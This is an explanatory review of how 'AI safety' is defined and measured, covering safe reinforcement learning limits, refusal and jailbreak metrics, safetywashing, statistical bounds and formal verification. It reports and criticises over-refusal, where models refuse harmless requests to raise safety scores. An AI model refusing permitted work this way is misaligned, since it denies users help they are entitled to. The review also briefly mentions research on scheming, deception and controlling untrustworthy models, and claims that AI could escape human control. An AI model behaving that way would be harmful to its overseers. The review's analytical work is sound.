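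| Amodei and colleagues | Harmful results that the designer did not intend | A learning system and its surroundings | No fixed point; compare with the designer's intention |
| *ARCHES* | Human extinction | Advanced AI, including future systems | How small the chance must be is an open question |
| NVIDIA's framework | Harm to users or organisations from undesirable behaviour | A model, or a product that contains one | Not part of the definition |

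The last column changes as much as the others. Engineers can stop when the remaining risk is tolerable, and they can debate what counts as tolerable. Most of the later definitions include no such stopping point to debate. The engineers' procedure would be hard to apply to extinction in any case, because it relies on experience and periodic review, and no one would survive to carry out the review.

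Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop on the science of safe AI used "safety" in several of these ways and a few others. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) found no single concise definition and grouped the participants' answers by whether they concerned the state of the system (a drone does not hit the ceiling, for example), attackers, or the people who deal with the system, who may feel unsafe even when it meets every technical criterion.

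### Concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains this spread using the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 argument that the meanings of words for harm tend to widen over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and directed at someone weaker. Its meaning then widened horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as adults shunning a colleague, and vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single act not meant to hurt.

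To show that the meaning of "safety" has also widened, Fearnley and Habli compare newer uses with an earlier definition from safety science, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They chose this definition because many authors already treat AI safety as an extension of engineering safety, because it underlies standards such as IEC 61508, and because it is settled enough for changes in meaning to show up against it.

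They argue that the horizontal creep has brought injustice and existential risk into the meaning of safety. Their examples of injustice include hiring and lending systems that disadvantage people by race or gender, and convincing fake news that weakens trust in democracy. Britain's AI Safety Institute included systemic discrimination among "safety-relevant properties", and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, counted poor labour practices in the making of AI as a safety concern. Existential risk covers the loss of human control over the future as well as death.

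The vertical creep concerns health. Safety engineers have long considered trauma and other severe psychological injury, and they study how a crowded cockpit display can exhaust a pilot. Writers on AI safety now add anxiety, loneliness, dependence on a chatbot, and distress from social media feeds that encourage constant comparison with others. Fearnley and Habli think the technology is largely responsible. A chatbot can adapt to the individual weaknesses of millions of users, which older machines could not.

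Fearnley and Habli see benefits in this widening but decline to say whether it is good or bad overall. Analysts who consider more kinds of harm can discover how the harms combine, and developers have to spell out which ones they have dealt with and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. The drawbacks include quarrels about what belongs in the field. Some people who build safe systems don't want to be associated with the movements behind existential-risk research. Others fear that the word will stop meaning anything. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace-safety agency also having to prevent discrimination. A vague word also makes it easier for a company to present general improvements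 in a model as progress on safety.

Fearnley and Habli's account doesn't fit the dates well as a history of machine learning. Concept creep requires an earlier period in which people used the word narrowly, and such a period is hard to find. Varshney's paper, the closest of the early texts to the engineering baseline, already covers discrimination and privacy. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) says the concern with catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety" itself. Amodei and colleagues mentioned the researchers who verify aircraft systems as one of the outside communities, not as their own predecessors. Fearnley and Habli allow for some of this in a footnote, where they explain that they are also comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. That claim differs from Haslam's, because "bullying" widened among people who were all studying bullying, whereas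 "safety" had separate histories in separate fields.

The baseline is also broader than it looks. Guide 51 counts damage to health as harm, which includes depression. Extinction would be the most severe injury rather than a new kind of injury. Fearnley and Habli could reply that engineers in practice looked for burns and fractures, and that a loss of human autonomy isn't an injury. Even so, in several of their examples the machines seem to have changed more than the definition did.

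Their argument works better as a comparison between two fields. A regulator can use it to identify harms that the writers of existing standards did not have in mind. It can't show that those writers' methods are sufficient for AI, and there is some reason to doubt they are. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that software safety engineering relies on people explicitly programming how a system controls its behaviour, which nobody does for a trained model.

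### What researchers publish as safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defend the connection with engineering by reviewing what researchers have written. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life. This gave 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383.

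Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers by the risk each one addresses. The eight types, from least to most common, are undesirable behaviour, changing conditions, adversarial attacks, unsafe exploration, lack of control, wrong specifications, lack of monitoring, and noise and outliers. The few papers about extinction fall under undesirable behaviour, the smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety work and that nobody should equate it with existential risk.

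The review refutes the idea that all AI safety research is about extinction. It gives weaker support to the claim about engineering, because that claim rests on resemblance. A paper on classifying blurred photographs resembles work in reliability engineering, but its authors may never have read a safety standard. The search terms also favoured the result, since a search for "robust" will find papers about noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and that they missed some company research and preprints. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the harmful-content sense of "safety" had little time to appear.

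More recent counts define safety differently. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They defined AI safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By this definition, the field grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), overtaking AI ethics. They put robustness in ordinary models in a separate category, so most of the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review would not count as safety.

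Few safety papers study catastrophe directly, even under a definition of safety that mentions it. Silva and Oduro found that 28 of 2,182 safety papers were about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Some of that work may well help to prevent a catastrophe, so the count of 28 does not measure researchers' motives.

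Only 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent in AI ethics. None named Black communities, whose neglect is the main subject of Silva and Oduro's paper. The 11 per cent may understate how often safety papers discuss victims, because Silva and Oduro did not count general references to "harmful content" or catastrophe, and an author may describe the victims in the body of a paper. Still, an engineer would expect to learn early on who could get hurt.

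Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. Silva and Oduro, by contrast, counted almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. The two studies cover somewhat different conferences and years, and they also use different definitions, since Roytburg and Miller count robustness as safety. Roytburg and Miller also found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same group, safety or ethics. This may help to explain why the two groups have kept different vocabularies even though both want to protect people from AI.

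### Defining AI safety by its purpose

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call all this work AI safety. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. As philosophers, they ask which definition would be best, regardless of what people mean by the word now. In their view, a good definition should explain what typical projects in the field have in common and help to reduce harm.

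They argue that a definition limited to future catastrophes does neither. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained such things, and a researcher who cares only about bombs could miss the common cause. The narrow definition would also keep experts on present harms out of political discussions about safety.

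They object that an engineering-only definition is either empty or too narrow. If "engineering" just means preventing harm, the definition is the same as their own. If it means using engineers' methods, the definition excludes work that nearly everyone regards as AI safety, such as philosophical arguments about whether an intelligent machine would have reason to seek power, or proposals to license the largest models. They add that, under the narrower definition, a company could claim to take safety seriously while ignoring everything except engineering.

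An engineer might fairly answer that licensing is already part of safety practice, as it is for nuclear plants. The argument about machines that seek power is harder to fit into that practice, because hazard analysis begins with a particular system and these machines don't exist yet.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal also has difficulties. Choosing a definition for its tendency to reduce harm, while assuming that a field will set its priorities well once it adopts that definition, nearly guarantees that "reducing harm" will be the definition chosen. To the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer, they reply that such work would keep its priority if it deserved it. This reply depends on funders being able to compare a small chance of extinction with a biased loan decision.

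Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that, under the catastrophic definition, one of two papers with similar experiments could count as safety research merely because it mentions future systems, while the other would not. Their own definition includes the word "aims", so it could also separate the same two papers if only one mentioned harm. More importantly for engineers, they define a field of research and not a property of a machine, so a hospital could not use their definition to tell whether its diagnostic program was safe.

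### A company that is "not safe"

A prominent use of the word in November 2026 fits none of these definitions very well. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led the effort and published the statement the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

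The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, although the company warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. "Safe" here describes the company's conduct and plans, not whether its models refuse harmful requests or whether anyone has been hurt.

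The signatories probably don't agree on what a safe AI company would be. They include Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Amodei and colleagues placed in the futurist community. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also names Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading figure in a movement that wants AI to develop faster. Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, now runs Anthropic.

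The statement criticises Anthropic for presenting itself as an "AI safety company", which could mean that the company operates safely or only that it works on safety. A firm that sells fire extinguishers is in the fire-safety business even if its own warehouse is a fire hazard, and someone has to inspect the warehouse to find out whether it is. Engineers inspect organisations in this way, as the investigators did when they found that Uber's managers rarely checked on their drivers. Those investigators could examine a particular car, a particular death and a set of procedures, but the charge against Anthropic mostly concerns a system that the company has not yet built.

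## What papers measure when they report safety

Machine learning papers usually support the claim that one system is safer than another with a number in a table. Papers on robots mostly report numerical penalties for unsafe behavior, called costs, and papers on language models report how often a model refused a request or gave a harmful answer. To estimate risk from such a number, an engineer would also need to know how severe each failure is, how often people encounter it, where the system operates, and how much risk is tolerable there.

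### Costs and limits in safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose a designer wants a warehouse robot to fetch parcels without hitting anything. The designer could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward each time it hits something, but it is hard to know in advance how large the penalty should be. If the penalty is small, the robot may learn to fetch parcels without avoiding collisions, and if it is very large, the robot may never learn to fetch parcels.

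Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually keep rewards and costs apart. They describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives a reward r and a cost c, and the next situation depends only on the present one and on the agent's action. Training looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that solves

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

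The sums run over the steps t of one episode, E is the average over many episodes, and d is a limit the designer chooses.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) turned this formula into a widely used test. In its simulated rooms, a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. The robot should stay out of "hazard" circles marked on the floor and avoid fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, sets the cost in its experiments to 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction, whatever the robot touched, and 0 at every other step. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit d is 25.

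A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint while taking 25 unsafe steps in every episode. It could also complete 39 episodes without a violation and spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth inside a hazard, because the average would still be 25 unsafe steps per episode.

Ray and colleagues appeal to safety engineering when they argue that a safety requirement usually has a point beyond which lowering the cost makes no meaningful difference, which is close to the idea of tolerable risk. But Safety Gym doesn't fix a limit, and the limit of 25 in their experiments didn't come from a hazard analysis. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used 20 on the same benchmark. Safety Gym is for comparing training methods, and for that purpose a shared limit is more useful than a justified one. Averaged over the 18 environments with constraints, one constrained method's cost above the limit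 was 2.6 per cent of an ordinary method's, but its reward was only 24 per cent of the ordinary method's.

The cost also doesn't reflect severity, since nudging a vase and hitting a gremlin both add 1. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) objects that an average like this treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, and proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. This is only a rough stand-in for severity, because a robot that leans on a vase for a minute would score worse than one that runs into a person at full speed. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines the "severity" of a violation as the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the limit, so an episode just under the limit has no violation.

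The limit of 25 is still in use. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. It called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes stayed below 25. One method met the limit on every task at the two harder levels but earned little reward. In some tasks, the cost has no obvious connection with harm. For example, a spider-like robot incurs a cost whenever a leg it should keep raised touches the floor.

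In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) reject positive cost limits for dangerous work. They argue that a robot near people must avoid all collisions, so a limit above zero explicitly permits what the designer wants to rule out. They trained their own method and ten earlier ones with a limit of zero on *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, and reported the share of episodes with no violations. On a task in which a simple robot moves between goals, their method had an average cost of 18. That policy would count as "safe" under the usual limit of 25, but only 68 per cent of its episodes were free of violations. On the harder tasks, no method came close to avoiding violations in every episode.

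An engineer would probably reject both limits because neither comes from an analysis of who could get hurt and how badly. Nobody can get hurt in Safety Gym, so there is no possible harm to base a limit on.

Some newer robot benchmarks do measure damage. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) describes one called OopsieVerse, which converts contact forces, temperature changes and spilt liquid into damage and gives every object a health score from 0 to 100. The robot completes a task safely only if every object stays above 95. These scores measure severity, but someone still has to decide whether a threshold of 95 is good enough for a teacup or a person's hand.

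### Refusals, attacks and automated judges

For language models, the simplest measure is the refusal rate. Researchers send a model harmful requests and look for stock refusal phrases in the answers. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) defines the rate as the number of answers containing such a phrase divided by the number of requests. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model fails to refuse or, in stricter versions, gives an answer that a judge considers harmful.

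The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Without this measure, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, pairs safe requests with unsafe ones of similar structure. A model that won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program has probably reacted to the word "kill".

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with better refusal scores tended to do worse on over-refusal, meaning they refused more harmless requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which analysed 134 models, found that one over-refusal test measured strictness of refusal in reverse, so stricter models scored worse. A developer can therefore improve a refusal score by making a model more cautious about everything, without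 making it better at recognising danger. People who meet too many needless refusals may switch to a less careful model, much as operators tape down an interlock that keeps stopping the blade.

Counting phrases is also unreliable, because a model can apologise and then answer anyway. Many researchers therefore use another language model to judge the answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used two judges from different model families on more than 7.1 million pairs of prompts and answers, since a single judge might apply the same standard of safety as the tested model. The judges agreed on borderline answers much more often when choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" than when choosing among three categories.

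*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, contains 538 plain queries and 8,877 versions of them altered by 21 attack methods. Its main result is the percentage of model answers that are unsafe, also broken down by type of risk and attack method. It includes reference labels based on a written policy, so researchers can check how often an automated judge flags a safe answer or misses an unsafe one. It has no set of ordinary harmless requests, so it can't measure over-refusal directly.

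Errors by the judge matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would report about 20 harmful answers, twice the true number. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, people agreed with more than 87 per cent of the automated judge's labels. A difference like the one in *SafeSteer*, between 2.87 and 0.91 per cent, means little unless the judge is much more accurate than that figure suggests.

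AgentHarm is a benchmark for agents, which are models that can use software tools. It gives each model harmful tasks with several steps, and a judge scores how many of the grading criteria the model met. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran the 44 basic tasks in AgentHarm's public test set on models released in 2024 and 2025. They subtracted the average score from 1, so that higher meant safer. Of the 18 models compared across three benchmarks, a small one, Llama-3.1-8B, scored highest at 0.89, and two models from Mistral scored lowest at 0.24. The score does not separate refusal from failure, so a model that tries to commit fraud and fails can get the same safety score as one that refuses.

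Llama-3.1-8B looked very different on R-Judge, in which models label 571 records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. It correctly recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this score was higher than those of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

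### Severity and exposure in benchmark scores

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 210 benchmarks with the engineering idea of risk. In 79 per cent of them, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. In benchmarks without severity levels, a rude joke and instructions for making a poison may well count equally toward the total.

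The benchmarks also leave out most of the context in which systems are used. Yu and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the benchmarks consisted of single exchanges, although a person in trouble may talk to a chatbot for hours. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 40 agent benchmarks ran in a sandbox, a closed environment in which actions have no outside effects. A sandbox sensibly prevents tests from causing real harm, but the results do not show who could get hurt in a particular installation.

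Yu and colleagues propose accounting for exposure by multiplying the share of each type of request that a model does not refuse by how common that type is in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxic language. Self-harm made up about 5 in 10,000 requests in a collection of real chats, and hateful or toxic content 14 in 10,000. The model would therefore fail to refuse roughly 1 request about self-harm and 7 involving hate or toxic language per 100,000 requests. A difference of less than three percentage points in refusal rates thus becomes a sixfold difference in how often such failures would occur. The method assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test items. It also does not account for severity, although one bad answer about self-harm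 may do more damage than many insults.

Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark about American teenagers' mental health that weights failures by severity and by how many teenagers are likely to encounter them. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5 per cent of the time. The estimated total potential harm was still about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, mainly because it was estimated to have 59 per cent of the users, compared with 3 per cent for the Anthropic model.

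These estimates depend on rough assumptions, and the automated judge agreed with an expert on only 77 per cent of 30 sampled answers. The estimates also describe potential harm across a country. A parent would care more about the risk to an individual teenager, which need not differ in the same proportion.

None of these measures includes a tolerable level, so they can't show whether a 99 per cent refusal rate is good enough for a particular use.

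### "Safetywashing"

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting general improvements as progress on safety. It came from the Center for AI Safety and several universities.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, reading and medical knowledge. They rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is

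capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer result.

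| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on overseeing AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers of the kind that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions across age, gender and race | 0.33 |
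| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to attempts to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could raise those scores just by building a bigger model.

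The choice of formula can matter as much as the property being measured. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent sure. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same general-knowledge test. The Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

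The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" recommends that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that designers look for tests where this correlation is low. It proposes defining AI safety research as a set of goals that researchers can measure separately from general progress in capability.

This advice is reasonable for deciding which research to fund, but not for choosing a product. A hospital wants a model that makes fewer false statements, whether the improvement came from general ability or special safety training. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models are less likely to cause accidents. They argue that such problems will probably shrink anyway, so researchers should work on those that remain or get worse, such as models giving help with weapons.

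The "around half" figure also depends on which tests are on the list. The list includes GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because GPQA's creators suggested using it for experiments on supervising AI. Few people would expect a physics question to measure safety, and leaving out such tests would lower the share.

Later studies support part of the finding. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks with the same label, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation to capability was negative. In one question from BBQ, a test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer John, but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more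 closely related to their reasoning scores than to other measures of bias. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

Desai and colleagues also found a problem that *Safetywashing* did not examine. Benchmarks that used an automated judge ranked models similarly, and a shared judging method predicted this similarity better than a shared subject did. These scores may therefore partly measure how well a model's style suits the judge. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. They don't take this as proof of bad design, because a word like "bias" can cover several things that need not be correlated.

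Wang and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about all such correlations. Their first seven models showed a strong trade-off between AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless records in R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, and several came from the same families, so their largest correlations are more trustworthy than their moderate ones.

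### What a clean test can show

Suppose that a model receives n harmful requests and gives no harmful answers. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. If a model passes all 400 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 0.75 per cent. A service that received 10,000 similar requests a day could still give up to 75 harmful answers daily. One failure among the 400 would raise the bound to about 1.2 per cent. If the judge overlooks one harmful answer in five, the bound is about 0.94 per cent even with no recorded failures.

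After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent, the highest that IEC 61508 allows for a SIL 2 function that is rarely called on. By the same rule, showing that a continuously acting function has fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour takes about 30 million hours without one. A fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night could complete those hours in about four months.

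As with the 0.91 per cent in *SafeSteer*, matching the SIL 2 figure proves little, because the result carries over to real use only if the trials are a random sample of real demands. Engineers can often arrange this for a shutdown valve, since they know the pressures and temperatures at which it has to close. A benchmark contains requests that researchers thought of, found or generated, and these may not be a random sample of what users ask.

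Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1 per cent of harmful requests in English and 4 per cent of those in Yoruba, and a service in Lagos receives equal numbers of both. Its true failure rate is 2.05 per cent. A tester who sends 400 prompts in English has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and would then report an upper bound of 0.75 per cent. That bound would be correct for a service that received only English requests, but too low for the one in Lagos. *AfriGuard* gives some reason to worry about this case, because models generally refused more of its unsafe prompts after translation into English.

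The trials may not be independent either. The 8,877 altered queries in *Who Judges the Judges?* come from 538 originals, about 16 versions of each. A model that has learned to recognise one original may well refuse all its versions, so 16 refusals can amount to little more than one piece of evidence. After a run with no failures, the formula gives a bound of 0.03 per cent with n = 8,877, but 0.56 per cent with n = 538.

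People also react to a test, unlike pressure in a pipe. Developers can train a model on published prompts, or on others very like them, and attackers look for whatever the prompts don't cover. A failure rate against deliberate attack depends on how hard the attackers try, so last year's rate may be a poor guide to this year's.

Benchmark failure rates can understate or overstate the risk in use. Yu and colleagues suggest treating them as lower bounds, but a benchmark made up entirely of clever attacks could easily exaggerate how often an ordinary customer gets a harmful answer.

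A company could avoid some of these problems by sampling its own records at random, but if 5 in 10,000 requests concern self-harm, as in the chats that Yu and colleagues used, a tester would have to go through about 600,000 requests to find 300 on that subject. Someone would also have to judge the answers reliably. The result would describe the people who used the service during the period sampled, and the version of the model they used.

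## What a guarantee covers in formal methods and in machine learning

A proof can settle cases that tests leave in doubt, provided it proves the statement that matters. Researchers in formal methods call some of the statements they prove "safety properties", a term with an exact meaning that has little to do with injury. Machine learning researchers also prove theorems and call the results guarantees, but many of these hold only on average or in most cases.

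### Safety as "nothing bad happens"

The term "safety property" comes from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which deals with programs that run several processes at once. The processes can interleave their steps in far too many orders to test. Lamport distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen.

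In Lamport's first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer, n, always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b, so the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. The proof shows, in essence, that this is true at the start and that no step of either process can make it false, so it stays true after any number of steps in any order. The proof would be the same whether or not a failure of the program could hurt anyone.

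Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. They describe a run of a program as an endless sequence of states σ, and a property P as the set of runs in which it holds. P is a safety property if

∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i: ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the run and β is any continuation of them. If a run violates a safety property, the violation has happened by some point in the run, and nothing later can undo it. With a liveness property, by contrast, any beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider put no other limit on what the "bad thing" can be. One of their examples is first come, first served, where the bad thing is that someone jumps the queue.

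Under these definitions, the IEC's requirement that the blade stop within one second of the cover lifting is a safety property, even though it sounds like something that must happen. If the blade is still spinning after one second, the violation can be observed. If the specification required only that the blade stop eventually, it would be a liveness property, and no recording of a spinning blade, however long, could show a violation.

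No finite record can refute a promise about a long-run failure rate, either. Suppose a developer promises that fewer than 1 per cent of a chatbot's answers will be harmful in the long run. Even after a hundred harmful answers in a row, the chatbot could behave well for long enough to bring the share below 1 per cent. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, the promise is therefore a liveness property rather than a safety property, although machine learning papers report rates of harmful answers under the heading "Safety".

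A useless system can also satisfy a safety property. A train that never leaves the depot never enters an occupied stretch of track, and a chatbot that refuses every request never explains how to make a bomb. An idle system usually satisfies a safety property. According to the software newsletter Computer Things, it always does, but a footnote by Alpern and Schneider gives an exception: "x has a different value at each step" meets their definition of a safety property, and an idle system violates it. Formal-methods researchers rule out the stationary train by adding liveness properties, such as the requirement that every waiting train eventually departs. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

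An engineer might not call a system safe just because it does nothing. Passengers could come to harm if their train stops in a tunnel and never moves again, and so could someone who asks a chatbot what to do about an overdose and gets a refusal.

### What else has to be right

A formal guarantee is a proof that a mathematical model of the system meets a specification, under assumptions about the system's environment. The proof can be valid even if the model, the specification or the assumptions are wrong.

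In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, would not fail because of its own bugs. Their model left out the descent itself and the transistors in the computer, so the guarantee did not cover a short circuit. Dickson cites an analysis in which programming failures make up about 20 per cent of the risk to Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

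The specification can similarly omit what people care about. A signalling program may never admit two trains to the same stretch of track at once, and this remains true even if a runaway wagon rolls onto that stretch without permission. But the passengers cared about collisions, which the specification didn't mention.

Lamport's proof assumes that reading or changing either of the program's two shared counters is an indivisible operation. On a computer where one process can read a counter while another is halfway through changing it, the buffer might overflow even though the proof is correct. Lamport stated this assumption and noted that a modified program would work with a weaker one, so an engineer who uses the result knows what to check.

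If the reasoning is wrong, there is no proof, and people now leave much of the reasoning to programs called verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property. An unsound verifier can certify a false statement. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but proves nothing.

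### Verifying neural networks

Most work on verifying neural networks concerns robustness, the property that all inputs close to a given one get the same label. In a common method, the verifier starts with the range of values each pixel may take, uses these ranges to calculate the range of each unit in the first layer, and continues through the network. If the lowest possible score for the right label is higher than the highest possible score for any other, the property holds.

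The ranges tend to become too wide because the verifier allows for combinations of values that can't occur together. If x lies between −1 and 1, simple range arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. Better verifiers track how values depend on each other. They also split the problem into cases, such as by whether a certain unit is on or off. Thirty such splits can produce more than a billion cases.

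Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights, but a network's inclusion doesn't mean that the tools can prove much about it. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Language models are larger, and in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small one with a few billion weights is far beyond what these tools can usefully handle. Qwen3-4B, the small model in *SafeSteer*, is that size.

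Soundness is also harder to achieve than it looked, because computers round numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right comes to 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Many verifiers analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, and the chip that runs it may add numbers in an order that varies between runs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee.

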